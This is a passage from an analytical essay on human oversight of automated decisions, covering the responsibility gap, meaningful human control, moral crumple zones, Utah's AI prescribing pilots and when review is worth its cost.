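Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, doubts that someone can always answer for what a machine does. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is responsible. Matthias argues that this is fair only if they can predict the machine's behaviour, and that nobody can, even in principle, predict the behaviour of a machine that learns. If so, nobody is responsible for the harm such a machine does. He concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility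 gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Keeping a human in the loop supplies someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't close the responsibility gap if that person can't detect the system's errors. If the analyst had no way of knowing that a summary left out a payment, she had no more control over that error than anyone else, and her signature only makes it appear that someone was responsible for it.

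A better reply to Matthias is that responsibility doesn't require predicting each mistake. Suppose a bank tests a tool on old loans and finds that 5% of its refusals are wrong. The bank can't tell which applicants will be wrongly refused, but it can expect a similar error rate in future, and if it uses the tool, it has chosen to accept those errors. Employers also answer for many of their employees' mistakes without being able to predict each one. This reply is weaker when staff use a general-purpose model for questions nobody tested, although the organisation still chose to allow that use.

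Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a fuller reply in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that people can control a system without directing each of its actions, if it meets two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
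- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The tool that excluded Esk fails the tracking condition. The purchasing department wanted suppliers with valid certificates, and Esk had one, but the tool responded to an old date in the database. The tool meets the tracing condition if the head of purchasing set the rule, knows how the tool applies it and accepts that she answers for it. It probably fails that condition if she bought it because a competitor had it, and nobody tested it.

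Neither condition requires a person to approve each order, and a simple restocking formula can meet both without that approval. A system whose reviewer has ten seconds per case may meet neither. The conditions are hard to measure, though, and people can disagree about whose reasons the system should track, since a lender and an applicant want different things from a credit tool. Green notes that "meaningful human control" has wide support as a principle for autonomous weapons but no agreed meaning.

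### When review does more harm than good

The simplest argument against having a reviewer is that she can make a good tool less accurate, as in the earlier calculation. If she does, and accuracy is what matters, the organisation should remove her. Green, following Bainbridge, argues that her task is nearly impossible, because organisations adopt the software for predicting better than people do and then ask people to check its predictions.

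However, the tool's accuracy was measured on past cases. A credit model that did well while interest rates were low may do badly when they rise, and a lender that removed its analysts because of the model's earlier results would have fewer people to notice. The argument is also weak where no right answer exists, as in the choice between Birch and Calder.

Cost is a separate objection, because even a reviewer who improves decisions may cost more than she saves. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *o* the over-reliance rate, *L* the average loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of one review. Leaving aside the good recommendations she spoils, reviewing is worthwhile if

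e × (1 − o) × L > c

Suppose 2% of a tool's orders for standard parts are wrong, the buyer who reviews them catches 40% of those, and each wrong order that goes through costs the company €200. Her review saves €1.60 per order on average. If each review takes three minutes and her time costs €40 an hour, the review costs €2, so the company loses money on it.

Whether a review is worth its cost can depend on whose losses count. Suppose 5% of a tool's loan refusals are wrong, the analyst again accepts 60% of the wrong ones, and each wrong refusal costs the lender €300 in profit. A ten-minute review then saves the lender €6 on average but costs €6.67, so a lender that counts only its own losses will drop it. If a wrong refusal also costs the applicant €2,000, perhaps because she loses the deposit on a flat, the review saves the two of them €46 on average, well above its cost.

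Waiting for a person to decide can also harm patients, since those who can't get an appointment get no human judgement at all. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, defends the state's experiments with AI prescribing by pointing to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. In the same article, the chief medical adviser of the company running one of the experiments asks whether dermatologists should spend their time on basic acne or on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The question is fair, even though he has a product to sell.

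### Rules that make a flawed system look safe

Green's main argument is about policies rather than individual reviewers. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defines it precisely. He argues that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise, but that the policies reassure officials and the public anyway. He concludes that the policies let agencies adopt flawed systems they should have fixed or abandoned.

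One of Green's examples is State v. Loomis, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court knew that the score might be inaccurate or unfair, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with this. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that the court's original worries return if it does.

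Green also argues that if a court won't trust a tool without human oversight, there is little evidence for trusting it with oversight. This is too strong as a general rule, because a tool can be too weak to use alone and still be worth using with a person. In the worked example of a fairly good reviewer, the tool was right 80% of the time alone and 84% with her help. But an agency would have to show that its own reviewers improve the tool's accuracy, and Green is right to ask for that evidence first.

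Much of his evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which an official can't check when making the decision. A summary is easier to check against its source, and the reviewers of default judgments did better with an assistant that directed them to the relevant passages. His premise about reassurance is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have rejected if the rules had not mentioned a reviewer.

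### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system. *Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column about her idea, applies it to the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, and to the safety driver in one of Uber's self-driving cars.

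One argument against human review is that it shields the people who chose and designed the tool from blame, which gives them less reason to prevent the next failure. The reviewer has little control over the tool, but people tend to blame whoever acted last.

Green describes a case in Detroit that fits this pattern. Police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

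The detective could still have looked for other evidence before anyone made an arrest, so "sloppy" may well be a fair description of his work. But blaming him is unfair when it lets the chief and the companies escape blame. Mitchell and colleagues see a similar imbalance with AI agents. They argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it currently falls on users, who lack the means to do it well.

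The crumple zone is a strong argument against making people answer for things they couldn't control, but a weaker one for letting software decide. If the company removed the reviewer, it could no longer blame her, but it could still blame the vendor or "the algorithm". Giving the reviewer real control would do more good, as would making someone who already has control answer for the tool.

### Positions in between

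An organisation can have a person decide only some classes of case, as when the buyer reviewed only orders from new suppliers. But Toma and Yusupov, like Bainbridge, worry that people left with only the hard cases may lose the expertise they need for them.

Green would move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency used an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This puts the burden on the people who choose the tool, and it could have stopped the Detroit system before anyone was arrested. But public approval takes time, and voters can approve a system that mostly harms a minority. Private companies don't answer to voters, so a regulator or a board would have to review their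 justifications, and a board may approve a tool because it saves the company money.

Utah is trying a third approach, in which doctors' approval is withdrawn in stages. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system studies photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne treatment. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's plan:

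| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| One, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Two, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

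To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments and must block or refer certain patients, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. A severe adverse event puts every prescription back under physicians' review.

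The design is sensible, but 100 patients is a small test. A system that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run has about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. Even if none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, which would be alarming for a skin cream. The real rate is probably far lower, but the first stage is too small to show this. Later sampling could also miss errors. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time, although side effects would reveal some of the errors.

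Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality. The physicians are approving a prescription that the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may be automation bias. Having two physicians helps, but both start from the same suggestion. Their agreement would be better evidence of quality if they wrote their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's.

An earlier Utah pilot shows what lighter review might miss. Doctronic's AI handles prescription renewals, and in the first phase a physician checked every one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. So in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09), the AI would have renewed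 a prescription that a physician wanted more information about. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

The state has since tightened the conditions for ending that first phase. Doctronic could originally apply to move on after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. This is an improvement, because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence of success with another. Utah's medical licensing board had wanted the pilot suspended, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to do so, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

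Removing human approval can also create a moral crumple zone. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in later phases Doctronic's AI will decide alone, but a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber. That physician may never have seen the case. Utah reduces the unfairness by requiring companies to insure against harm from the AI or pay for it themselves, and Doctronic has accepted liability alongside its physicians. Michelle Mello of Stanford, cited by TechTarget, still finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability. She also warns that once a tool is in place, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

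### Four decisions

Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. Two other considerations matter for whether a person should decide, namely how easily she can check the advice and how many decisions there are. These are typical values for four decisions:

| Decision | Stakes | Can it be undone? | Can a reviewer check the advice? | Volume |
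|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder | Low | Usually, by returning or using up the stock | Easily | Hundreds a day |
| Loan refusal | High for the applicant, low for the lender | Partly, if she can borrow elsewhere in time | Partly, since nobody learns whether she would have repaid | Hundreds a day |
| Dismissal | High | Rarely in full | With effort, by talking to people | A few a year |
| Plant shutdown | Very high | A stop can, an explosion can't | Hard in the time available | Rare |

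For a routine reorder, the arguments for leaving the decision with a person are weak. Mistakes cost little and show up quickly, and software can do most of the checking, for example by blocking any order three times larger than usual. Companies have let formulas place such orders for more than half a century. The company should name someone who answers for the system and send unusual orders to a buyer.

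A loan refusal is harder because the volume makes review expensive and most of the harm falls on the applicant. Some lenders might prefer to refuse automatically and offer a human review to anyone who complains. Green objects that this leaves people whom the decision has already harmed to seek a review, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so. A lender could approve clear cases automatically and have an analyst decide the refusals that are close to the approval threshold. If 60 of a day's 300 refusals are close, reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 10 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 300. The other 240 applicants still need protection, because a tool can assign high confidence to a wrong result. The lender could send a random sample of their cases to analysts and check the overall results for discrimination.

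A manager should decide whether to dismiss an employee, because the important facts are often missing from the record and the employee deserves reasons from someone who could have decided differently. With only a few cases a year, even spending a full day on each takes little time overall. The manager may still be unfair, because she may dislike the employee or want to hide her own mistakes. A language model could help by looking for evidence in the employee's favour, but only if she asks it to. Okumura's experiment with management prompts suggests that asking a model to "help me explain why we are letting him go" is a bad way to find out whether the company should dismiss him.

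Requiring a person to approve a plant shutdown can add a dangerous delay. Suppose software at a chemical plant warns that a pump may fail. Stopping the plant costs €200,000 and an explosion would cost €50 million, so stopping is worthwhile on cost alone if the chance of an explosion is above 0.4%. If one warning in 50 is real, the chance is 2%, and the plant should stop every time. But there is about a 55% chance that the first 30 warnings will all be false, and by then the operators may be ignoring them.

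A safer arrangement is to let a fixed safety rule or any operator stop the plant at once, but to require a named engineer's approval to restart it or to keep it running despite a warning. At Three Mile Island, operators whose instruments had misled them cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. This arrangement suits plants where stopping is safe. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, as it could be at a power station that supplies a hospital, the engineer has to weigh the risk of stopping against the risk of continuing, and she needs to have practised this beforehand.
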